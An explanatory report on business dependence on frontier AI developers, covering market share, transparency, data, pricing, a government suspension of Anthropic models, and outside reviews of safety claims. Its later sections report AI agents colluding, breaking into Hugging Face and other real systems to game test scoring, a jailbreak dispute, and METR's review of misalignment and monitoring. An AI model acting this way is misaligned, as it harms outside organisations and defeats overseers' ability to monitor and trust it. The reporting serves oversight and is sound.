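# Business trust in frontier AI developers and the demand for independent oversight

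## Who supplies the most capable AI models to businesses, and what can customers check?

A few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train AI models at or near the highest level of general capability. These companies are called frontier developers, and many businesses pay to use their models. A business customer, which surveys often call an enterprise, is an organisation that buys access to a model or builds a product on it. The customer depends on the developer for the model's safety, security and reliability, and must rely on the developer's own statements for much of this. Independent oversight means that a private or public body outside the developer's control checks the developer's claims and conduct.

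Definitions differ on how close to the leading models a company must be to count as a frontier developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers from more than two dozen organisations propose outside audits, counts a general-purpose model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. A year is a wide margin because AI advances so quickly, and it includes more companies than the three just named.

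"Trust in AI" can also mean several things, and an answer about one is weak evidence about the others. Suppose a bank uses a model to sort loan applications. It may trust the model's output because it compared a few thousand results with its own staff's decisions. It may or may not also trust the developer to guard its data or hold back an unsafe product. Or it may feel safe only because a loan officer reviews every case, which is confidence in its own controls and requires little trust in the developer.

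### From developer to final user

Customers can get a model most directly through the developer's API (application programming interface), which lets their software send a request and receive the model's answer. The model stays on machines that the developer owns or rents. A cloud provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google may also host the model and sell it alongside its other services. Software vendors build products on models from either source, and the employees or members of the public who use those products may not know which model they are using.

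Each added company separates the customer further from the developer. A hospital that buys a program for summarising doctors' notes, for example, has a contract with the software vendor, the vendor has one with a cloud provider, and the cloud provider has one with the developer. If the hospital wants to know how the developer tested the model, it has to ask the vendor, which may not know either. Some companies fill several places in the chain. Google trains models, rents out computing and sells office software with its models inside. Microsoft built its Copilot assistants on OpenAI's models.

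Large companies use all of these routes. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) surveyed 100 executives at companies in the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies. According to the firm's account, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026), companies were moving towards ready-made applications for most uses, and 65% preferred an established software supplier where one offered a suitable product. About 80% were comfortable with the developer hosting the model directly, up from about 40% in March 2024.

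An open-weight model shortens the supply chain because its developer publishes the trained parameters. A customer can run the model on its own or rented machines and decide when to change versions.

### How concentrated is the market?

The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures published the newest spending estimates on 3 November in its annual report, *2026* (2026). By September 2026, businesses worldwide were spending on deployed AI at a yearly rate of $176.8 billion, up from $33 billion a year earlier. Frontier developers received 69% of that money, including spending on their own applications such as coding agents, up from 50% the year before. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together account for 95% of spending on access to models through an API, up from 88%.

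These estimates come from Menlo, an investor. They are based on a survey of nearly 400 business decision-makers, all in the United States, conducted between 8 and 26 September, according to the Chinese business reporter 岳 (2026) in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*. That is a small sample for a worldwide total. Menlo also has a financial interest in the ranking because it has invested substantially in Anthropic, as TechBriefly's *anthropic overtakes openai in enterprise ai market* (2025) noted when an earlier Menlo survey put Anthropic first.

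Payment records offer a check on what executives tell pollsters. Ramp provides corporate cards and expense-management tools to roughly 50,000 American companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic subscription surge cuts into OpenAI's lead* (2026), and each month it counts how many of them pay each AI company. Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian (2026), reported in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that 56.8% paid for some AI product in October 2026. Ramp makes its money by helping companies manage expenses, so it has less obvious reason than an investor to favour one developer. However, its customers may not be representative of American businesses. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) points out that the count also leaves out free tools, AI features inside other software and the intensity of use. The first two omissions probably lower Google's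 count the most.

The January 2026 a16z survey covers only companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. It did not use a random sample, and Wang and colleagues warn that it may over-represent companies that are ahead in adopting AI. They also disclose that a16z is an investor in OpenAI. OpenAI received about 56% of the surveyed companies' spending on models. The executives surveyed expected that share to fall to 53% during 2026, with Anthropic and Google at 18% each, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast*.

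Two further surveys come closer to measuring everyday use. For *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), the polling company Morning Consult asked 3,003 American decision-makers in July which AI products their organisations had approved or were using; 500 of them worked at companies with 5,000 or more employees. In August, the news site VentureBeat asked businesses which platform they mainly build their AI agents on. Marshall (2026) reported answers from 162 businesses in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*.

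| Source and period | What the figures count | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, September 2026 | Share of business spending on models through an API | 31% | 55% | 9% |
| Kharazian, October 2026 | Share of Ramp's customers that pay the company | 40.6% | 44.8% | – |
| Wang and colleagues, January 2026 | Share of 100 large companies with the models in production | 78% | 44% | – |
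| Morning Consult, July 2026 | Share of the largest companies that approve or use the product | 44% | 20% | 47% |
| Marshall, August 2026 | Share of 162 businesses that name it their main agent platform | 33% | 11% | 24% |

Only the first and last rows show shares of a total; in the others, one company can count towards several suppliers. The rows differ on who leads, and each investor's survey put the company it had invested in first. The choice of respondents probably explains much of the difference. Menlo's mid-2025 survey of 150 technical decision-makers at large companies and start-ups already had Anthropic ahead of OpenAI, by 32% to 25%. Half a year later a16z found OpenAI far ahead, but it had left out start-ups, including the coding start-ups that use models heavily. Much business use also reaches the developers through other companies' software. Among the largest companies in Morning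 Consult's survey, Microsoft Copilot, at 73%, ranked above all three developers' own products.

The two investors have opposite stakes, but they agree that a few developers take most of the money. Individual customers can still have several suppliers. In the a16z survey, 81% of companies were testing or using three or more model families.

Open-weight models account for 19% of the tokens (the word fragments by which developers measure use) that American businesses consume, but only 4% of what those businesses spend on models. Lower prices explain the gap. Open models cost about $0.13 per million tokens on average and closed models about $0.70, according to 岳, and at those prices 19% of the tokens comes to roughly 4% of the bill. Chinese companies receive 89% of the spending on open models. Few businesses use open models so far. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* puts the share at 6.4%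 of businesses that buy AI, and says even that is probably too high because Ramp counts customers of routing platforms, which also sell access to closed models. The count would miss companies that run open models on their own machines.

Business spending on AI is also concentrated. In Ramp's data, 1% of businesses account for 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, and most of that 1% are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. The median firm spends $16.32 per employee per month on AI, while the median in the top 1% is about $10,200. A developer might well answer a long security questionnaire for one of these top spenders, but the ordinary business customer has little bargaining power.

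### What a customer can see, and what it cannot

Customers face what economists call information asymmetry, where the seller knows more than the buyer about the product's quality. The standard example is the used car market. Suppose half the cars on a lot are sound and worth $10,000, and half have a hidden fault and are worth $4,000. Sellers know which are which but buyers don't, so buyers offer about $7,000, the average value. Owners of sound cars would rather keep them than sell at that price, which leaves the faulty cars. Buyers then learn to offer even less, and honest sellers lose sales they should have made. An independent mechanic solves this problem by letting sellers prove that their cars are sound.

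A business customer can test a model thoroughly by running its own documents through it, comparing suppliers on its own tasks and counting the errors. These tests are better evidence of whether the product does the job than anything a developer publishes. But they cover only the uses the customer tried, and the product changes. Free Systems' *Model Cards* is a collection covering 28 models from nine developers. OpenAI alone accounts for nine of the models, released between April 2025 and September 2026, or about one every two months.

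For the rest, customers read what the developer chooses to release. A system card, also called a model card, describes a new model, the tests the developer ran and the risks it found. The system card for GPT-6 Astra is about 28,000 words long. Developers also publish safety policies that commit them to certain tests and safeguards. Many can also show accountants' reports, such as a SOC 2 report on a service company's security controls, or certificates, such as one for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI work.

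Customers rarely learn in any detail what data went into training. They cannot see how the developer uses its models internally, including models it has not released, or inspect the security protecting the model's parameters and other customers' data. When a developer releases a model, outsiders do not learn who objected or what evidence the company weighed. Even the test results in a system card are hard to use because, as Brundage and colleagues explain, outsiders can rarely tell from public information exactly how a test was run, whether its conclusions hold more generally, or whether the developer softened or withheld bad results.

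*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic measure of this gap, though it is a year old. Researchers at Stanford and other universities scored 13 AI companies out of 100 on what they disclose about how they build their models, the models themselves and the effects of their use. The average was about 41. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs averaged 78, with IBM scoring 95. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group of seven that averaged 36. xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, at 14 each.

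Companies disclosed least about training data, the computing power used in training, how customers use the models and the effects of that use. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests on which it reports scores. A model trained on the test questions will do better on the test than in actual use, and buyers who compare published scores cannot correct for that.

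The average had been 58 in 2024, but the drop is hard to interpret because the researchers rewrote many of the indicators and added companies in between. Some of the decline does reflect reduced disclosure. AI21 Labs, despite its high score, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. Effort also affects scores. Companies that prepared their own reports for the index scored considerably higher, and the researchers had to collect the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic. The index also measures disclosure rather than conduct, so a company could earn a point by fully describing a poor security practice.

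The three developers that receive most of the spending score around the middle of the index, which is hard to square with the idea that customers reward openness. The three top scorers do all sell mainly to businesses, which suggests that business customers can get information out of a supplier, or at least that some suppliers think openness sells. Wan and colleagues suppose that the big companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one, and they expect current market forces to bring no improvement on many of the topics that companies disclose least. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers of open-weight models, averaged 30, so a customer can run their models on its own machines and still know little about how the companies made them.

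Publishing more information would only partly help customers. Some of what is missing is confidential for good reason, since a detailed account of a company's defences would help a thief. Much of the rest takes an expert to interpret. A used-car buyer who can't judge an engine has the same problem, and solves it by sending a mechanic to inspect the engine and report back.

### The vocabulary of assurance

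A business may trust a developer that is not trustworthy, or reject one that is. In the a16z survey, Wang and colleagues interpret businesses' growing comfort with direct hosting as a sign that trust in frontier developers has risen materially since early 2024. Good experience with the products may justify some of that increase. But the survey did not examine the developers' practices, so it does not show whether they became more trustworthy, and the Transparency Index gives no sign that outsiders gained more information about those practices over roughly the same period.

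Assurance is evidence from a qualified outsider that a claim is true or that a company meets a standard. Several kinds of work can produce this evidence. To see how they differ, suppose a developer says it deletes its business customers' prompts after 30 days.

Verification means checking whether the statement is true, in this case by searching the storage systems for prompts older than 30 days. Evaluation means judging whether the practice meets some standard. Keeping prompts for 30 days may suit a marketing agency but be far too long for a hospital, so the statement can be true even if the practice isn't good enough. In AI, "evaluation" also has the narrower meaning of running a model through a set of tests and scoring the results. An evaluator such as METR, a non-profit research organisation, may do that or may review a developer's safety practices more broadly.

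An audit is a systematic examination of an organisation's records, systems and claims against stated criteria, and it can include both verification and evaluation. Brundage and colleagues want both in what they call frontier AI auditing, and they add an important condition, that auditors have "deep, secure access to non-public information". They also propose four AI Assurance Levels to grade audits by how much the auditors take on trust. Certification is a certifying body's formal statement that an organisation meets a particular standard. Customers usually see the certificate but not the working papers behind it, so they can learn no more from it than what the standard required the certifier to check.

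A developer's own staff can also verify and evaluate, often with more skill and better access than any outsider, but their findings still come from the company selling the product.

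## How can dependence on a few AI suppliers harm a business?

A business that builds on a frontier developer's model gives up some control over its data, its costs and how its product behaves. The developer may hurt that business through a choice or a mistake, or because a court or government forces it to act. Outside reviewers can inspect a developer's practices before anything goes wrong, but they are much less likely to foresee a commercial or political decision.

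### Exposure of confidential data

When a law firm asks a model to summarise a contract, the firm sends the contract to machines controlled by the developer or a cloud provider. The developer usually keeps a copy of the request and the answer for a while, partly to look for misuse. While the copy exists, someone could steal it, an employee could read it, or a court could demand it. The developer could also train later models on it, and models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data.

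OpenAI and Anthropic promise not to train on business customers' data unless the customer agrees. A customer cannot check this, but a reviewer with access to the training data could.

A court order can stop even an honest AI developer from deleting data as promised. In May 2025, a US court hearing The New York Times' copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve records of its models' output that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI said the order covered API customers, except those with a special agreement under which it stores nothing, and did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise. The duty to keep new records ended that September. An auditor could have found in April that OpenAI's deletion system worked correctly, and OpenAI would still have had to keep customers' data in June. A list of which customers' data OpenAI stored would have been a more useful warning, since a court can only order a company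 to preserve data that exists.

Developers can also change their terms. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it began requiring that customers' data be kept for 30 days. The rule applied to all traffic, and even large business customers could not opt out, according to FoxxeLabs' *Anthropic's Fable 5 Shut Down by US Government*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company needs the records to study and stop attempts to get past the model's safeguards, and admits that the rule "carries real costs for us with customers". A business might reasonably want strong safeguards without stored data, but Fable 5 did not offer that option. Anthropic stated the rule openly, but customers would need an independent reviewer to learn who can open the stored records and whether Anthropic really deletes them after 30 days.

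### A supplier that competes with its customers

A software company that builds on a frontier model pays a supplier that could make the same product. The supplier can see which uses are growing, pays no markup on the model, and can give its own product the newest version first. Frontier developers already sell their own coding agents, so they compete with the coding start-ups that are among their best customers.

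An AI supplier can cut off a business's access to its models with little warning. In June 2025 Windsurf, which sold a coding tool, announced that Anthropic had cut off nearly all of the start-up's direct access to several Claude models with less than five days' notice. Anthropic had recently launched its own coding tool, Claude Code, and the press was reporting that OpenAI would buy Windsurf. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd for the company to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said that computing capacity was short and that Anthropic wanted to reserve it for lasting partners.

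In that case a supplier was protecting itself from a rival. Many businesses have a different fear, that a developer will study how they use its model and then copy their product, but there is less evidence for this. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) describes executives who are wary of frontier developers as competitors and reports that some American companies use open-weight models partly as protection, but it names no company that lost its market to a developer that copied its product.

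An auditor could usefully check whether the people who design a developer's products can see customers' prompts and usage figures. But customers still wouldn't learn whether the developer plans to enter their market next year, because an auditor who discovered such a plan would almost certainly have to keep it secret.

### Price rises

Customers write instructions, build tests and train staff around a particular model, and they have to redo some of this work if they switch. A supplier can therefore raise its price somewhat before customers leave. Bills can also rise without a price increase, because a newer model may produce more text for the same task.

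When Google moved its Gemini 2.5 Flash model from preview to full release in June 2025, it doubled the price of input from $0.15 to $0.30 per million tokens. Output had cost $0.60 per million tokens, or $3.50 with extended reasoning, and Google replaced both prices with a single price of $2.50. Customers that used reasoning could pay less, while those that used the model for simple tasks without reasoning paid about four times as much for output.

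Daryl Plummer, an analyst at the research and advisory firm Gartner, believes costs are rising generally. He told a conference in November that companies are "spending 18 times more" than two years ago to get an AI project that succeeds (Martins, 2026, *Gartner says CIOs must apply the brakes on AI*). He called this "AI inflation during a trust recession". However, the figure is for spending, and heavier use probably accounts for much of the increase. Developers can also fairly answer that the price of any given level of performance has fallen steeply as newer models have replaced older ones.

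Businesses resist high prices. Gizmodo cites Ramp data on 70,000 businesses, in which Fable 5 accounted for only 11% of Anthropic's revenue from business customers, far less than the older and cheaper Opus 4.8. But customers can fall back on an older model only while the developer keeps selling it. An outside review can add little on price, because customers can read the price list and a contract can fix a price for a time.

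### Withdrawal of a model

Developers retire old models to free up machines for new ones. Any software that requests a retired model by name stops working until the customer chooses a replacement. Changing the name takes minutes, but testing the new model takes far longer because it may handle the same instructions differently. A bank or hospital may also need several rounds of internal approval before it can use the new model.

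OpenAI released GPT-4.5 as a preview in February 2025. In April it gave customers three months' notice that it would remove the model from its API on 14 July, less than five months after its release. It said that its newer GPT-4.1 performed as well or better on many tasks at a much lower cost. OpenAI had warned at the launch that it might not offer GPT-4.5 through the API for long, so customers that built products on it took a known risk.

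Anthropic commits to at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. That is probably enough for a company that uses a model to draft marketing copy, but much too short for one that needs a regulator or safety board to approve each change. Customers have little need for an auditor here, because the terms are public and they can check from the record whether a developer has kept its word.

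### Unannounced changes in behaviour

A developer can also change a model without changing its name. The developer may adjust the model's parameters, rewrite the hidden instructions that accompany each request, tighten a safeguard or move the model to different machines. Suppose an insurer tests a model on 2,000 claims in March and finds that it misreads 2% of them. If the developer changes the model in April, the insurer may keep relying on the 2% figure after it stops being accurate.

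An AI supplier can make its product worse by accident. In September 2025, Anthropic said three faults in its systems had made Claude's answers worse over the previous weeks. In the worst hour, one fault sent 16% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to the wrong machines. Users had complained, but Anthropic's own tests had not detected the problem. The company said it never deliberately lowers quality to cope with high demand.

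Other changes are deliberate. According to FoxxeLabs, Fable 5 could detect when a user was developing frontier language models, and it then limited its own abilities without telling the user. Anthropic did this by changing the user's prompt, altering the model's internal calculations as it ran, and slightly adjusting its parameters. The company estimated that the limits affected 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Acta Verum's *Fable 5 vs Opus 4.8 vs GPT-5.5 vs Gemini Pro* gives the same share of traffic and traces it to the model's system card. Both sources are small websites, but they agree on the main point. By contrast, Fable 5 visibly passed risky requests about hacking or biology to the older Opus 4.8.

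The numbers are small, but a customer that gets a poor answer may still wonder whether it is one of the few affected. The hidden limits also applied to organisations doing the same kind of work as Anthropic, which could add to customers' existing suspicion that the company favours itself.

Anyone who read the whole system card could have learned about these limits, so a reviewer could easily have warned customers in plain words. The faults of 2025 were harder to catch because they appeared and disappeared within weeks, and an annual audit might have missed them. The best protection is to run the same set of questions every day and look for changes in the answers, which a customer can do without the developer's help.

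### Access cut off by a government

On 12 June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mythos 5, the more dangerous of the two, was very good at finding and exploiting software security flaws. Fable 5 was a version with more safeguards, intended for general sale, and had been available for three days.

Late on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring it from giving any foreign national access to two of its models without a licence. The restriction applied even inside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Its other models stayed available.

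The dispute was about a jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated one that could turn Fable 5 into a cyber weapon. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. According to Sacks, the government asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused.

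Anthropic described a much less serious problem. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a technique that amounted to asking the model to read some software and fix any flaws. In the demonstration that Anthropic reviewed, the technique found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if the government applied the same standard to everyone, no frontier developer could release a new model.

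Later tests mostly supported Anthropic's account. Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Amazon and the government tested the jailbreak together and found that it also affected models less capable than Fable 5, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic added safeguards before the government lifted the controls, which suggests that its earlier safeguards had room for improvement.

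Export controls usually restrict shipments of goods or transfers of technical information to foreigners. The Commerce Department can immediately impose a new restriction on a single company, without public consultation, by sending it an "is informed" letter. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. In Anthropic's case, the department relied on two powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One comes from a 2018 law and allows interim controls on new technologies that are essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

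In a new step, the department treated the use of a model over the internet as an export, even though the customer never receives the parameters. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January 2026 to bring some remote access under export controls, which suggests lawmakers thought the department lacked this power. Rozenshtein still considered the legal theory plausible on its face. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that such letters are common but called the breadth of this one unprecedented.

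The government did not publish the letter or explain what would end the ban, so customers had little information to plan with. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and were not required to, according to S&P Global (2026).

When Fable 5 was suspended, many customers had only been trying it out for later use, and they went back to GPT-5.5 or Anthropic's earlier Opus models, The Next Web reported. For work that relied heavily on coding, this was a significant step down. Anthropic could redirect requests to its older models automatically, but Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* advised customers not to depend on that. It told them to list every process that used Fable 5 or Mythos 5, rank the processes by importance, and decide for each one whether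 an older model or a competitor's would do. Where only a frontier model was good enough, the work might have to go back to people. Gartner also judged that the immediate damage was limited because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days. If the same order had come a year later, it could have stopped thousands of finished products.

At least one customer sued the government over the order, although Anthropic was the company that had switched off Fable 5. Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company with employees in Canada, filed the suit on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order, as The Next Web (2026) and Mayer Brown describe. Its complaint claimed a contractual right to Fable 5 and called the model "integral to building and operating its platform", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). That is a strong claim,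 given that the model had been on general sale for three days.

Customers regained access in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to selected American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July for customers who bought it directly from Anthropic. Those who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer. Mythos 5 stayed limited to about 100 approved American organisations, according to Info-Tech Research Group. By August the administration had a framework for access to new models before release, which the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes as voluntary "in name only".

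Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. They found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic told customers at the launch that narrower jailbreaks were possible. Customers could therefore have known about the kind of weakness that caused the trouble without having any reason to expect the model to become unavailable.

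A reviewer could have pointed out two risks. First, Anthropic had no quick way to separate its users by nationality, so even an order about foreigners would cut off American companies. Second, Anthropic faced a political risk, because the Defense Department had labelled it a supply chain risk in February and Anthropic was fighting that decision in court. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, so a customer that considered only the technical risks would have missed what set Anthropic apart from its competitors.

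### Do frontier developers meet business standards?

In September 2026 Gartner argued that frontier developers do not yet meet the standards businesses expect from a supplier, citing the short lifespans of their models as one reason. It also reported that 86% of chief information officers, the executives who run a company's technology, see AI risk growing faster than AI value.

iStart's *AI isn't ready* quotes a similar, earlier warning from Plummer that suppliers such as OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta were "fully innovation ready, but not fully enterprise ready". At the time, Gartner advised relying on the largest cloud companies for a big rollout. That may help with support and contracts, but it would not have helped in June 2026, when customers who had bought Fable 5 through a cloud company were the last to get it back.

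The 86% figure is weaker evidence against the developers than it first appears, because CIOs were comparing risk and value in their own organisations, and much of that risk comes from what the organisations do themselves. *AI risk is rising faster than AI value* (Gibson, 2026) reports Gartner's finding without the percentage, alongside several related surveys. In a survey of more than 2,000 CIOs and technology executives, 71% of organisations expected to deploy AI agents within a year, but only 21% had the means to govern them. In another survey, of 303 CIOs and managers of technology risk, only 25% of CIOs aligned their technology risks with their business risks. A company in that position would see its risks grow whichever developer it used. Gartner also has some reason to stress these risks, because it sells advice on managing them.

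The criticism that models have short lifespans is more solid because anyone can check when developers release and retire them. Developers can reasonably reply that customers want the improvements, and that running every old model forever would leave less computing power for new ones. But Ramp's data showed businesses spending far more on Opus 4.8 than on the newer Fable 5. Many businesses may therefore be in less of a hurry for new models than developers are, although Opus's lower price would explain their choice just as well.

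## Have outside reviews borne out AI developers' safety claims?

Outside reviewers in 2026 mostly agreed with frontier developers that the risk of a catastrophe was low, but they often found the evidence weaker than the developers had made it seem. The evaluator METR did most of these reviews, although Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not independent enough to act as a check. METR's pilot study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, also covered Google and Meta, but the more detailed reviews below concern Anthropic and OpenAI.

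The reviews deal mainly with very severe harms. Business customers can learn little from them about whether a model will summarise a contract correctly, but they do get a rare chance to see how well outside checks support a developer's statements.

### Anthropic's case that misalignment risk is low

A model is misaligned if it acts against the intentions of the people who build or use it, for example by cheating on a task. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covers the models the company had on 15 July, including Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. In February it had rated it as very low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

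*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains Anthropic's long argument in plain terms. Anthropic lists eight ways a model could cause a catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research, hiding flaws in code to help later models, or copying itself to machines outside the company. It then considers misalignment it has already seen, unknown misalignment that would affect a model's behaviour everywhere, and unknown misalignment that would appear only in certain situations. For each, it asks how likely the misalignment is to exist, how much harm it would probably do, and how likely the company is to fail to stop it. The risk is the product of the three answers, so one very low answer can keep the risk low.

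Much of this depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to be able to misbehave without Anthropic's monitoring detecting it. If that is right, a clean record is good evidence that nothing is wrong. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned. A clean record lowers that chance to about 1% if monitoring would catch such a model nine times out of ten, but only to about 7% if monitoring would catch it three times out of ten.

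On 20 October, METR published its review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained material missing from the public one. They did not have wider access to Anthropic's systems or records, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to block the review or redact parts of it, but it redacted nothing. METR changed none of its conclusions after hearing Anthropic's comments.

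METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, possibly for good security reasons, made them think its monitoring was weaker than someone reading only that version would conclude.

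METR's main reason for agreeing also weakens as models become more capable. Anthropic has released several models since July, and customers should not assume that the October verdict covers these newer models.

METR had reached similar conclusions before. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, though it found several steps of Anthropic's argument weak. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample and the wording of the questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the claim on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including METR's own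 tests.

Such tests are becoming less informative about what models cannot do. Before Mythos 5's release in June, METR (2026) gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model did well enough that METR could not set an upper limit on its abilities. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on past trends and limited information from Anthropic.

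### The speed of Anthropic's research

Anthropic uses its models to help develop their successors. Its safety policy includes an early-warning threshold, which it would reach if AI's help made progress twice as fast as it was before that help. In August, Anthropic judged that it had not reached this threshold.

METR had much better access when it examined that judgement. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that, from 15 October, Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team had, and gave up any veto over the publication of METR's risk analysis. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that the August report had understated how much Anthropic's research was accelerating. METR agreed that the catastrophic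 risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research.

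Readers cannot check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Customers can therefore compare an outsider's judgement with the developer's, which is an improvement, but they must still take most of the reasoning on trust.

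On 10 November Anthropic announced in an amended filing with the US securities regulator that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. So Anthropic and METR now agree about the threshold but may still disagree about the July models. For a business, faster research probably means more frequent model changes and less time for anyone to test each new model.

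### Agents that broke into other companies' systems

Developers test how well a model can hack by having agents attack practice targets. An agent is a program that uses a model to carry out many steps on its own. Developers usually switch off their products' safeguards for these tests to measure everything the model can do. This is safe only if the agents cannot reach real systems, and in the summer of 2026 it emerged that some agents had reached them.

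Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had done this during an internal hacking test, after finding a way onto the internet. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, as saying that the company should "share far more details" so that others could learn from the case.

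Fuller accounts followed on 26 August. OpenAI published a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published their own findings. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that people had previously thought only one or two agents were involved.

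The investigators also revised OpenAI's July explanation that the models broke in to get the test answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly looking for information about how the test was scored, so they could fool the scoring. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve honestly. OpenAI deserves some credit for these corrections, because it let the investigators work at its offices and gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts.

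According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week afterwards. OpenAI acknowledges that in late May, well before the breach, one of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant what the team had seen was, and the company restarted the tests.

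OpenAI's most important statement for business customers is probably that the incident did not affect customer data. The outside investigators did not examine that question. They spent six days on the case and looked mainly at 7 to 13 July, leaving out the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check what the models had done inside its network, but customers are still relying on OpenAI and an adviser it chose.

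OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, described three cases in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of outside organisations. Because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, a company that built the tests, the models had internet access although they were told they had none. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and was somewhat reassured that its most recent model had stopped after identifying its target as real.

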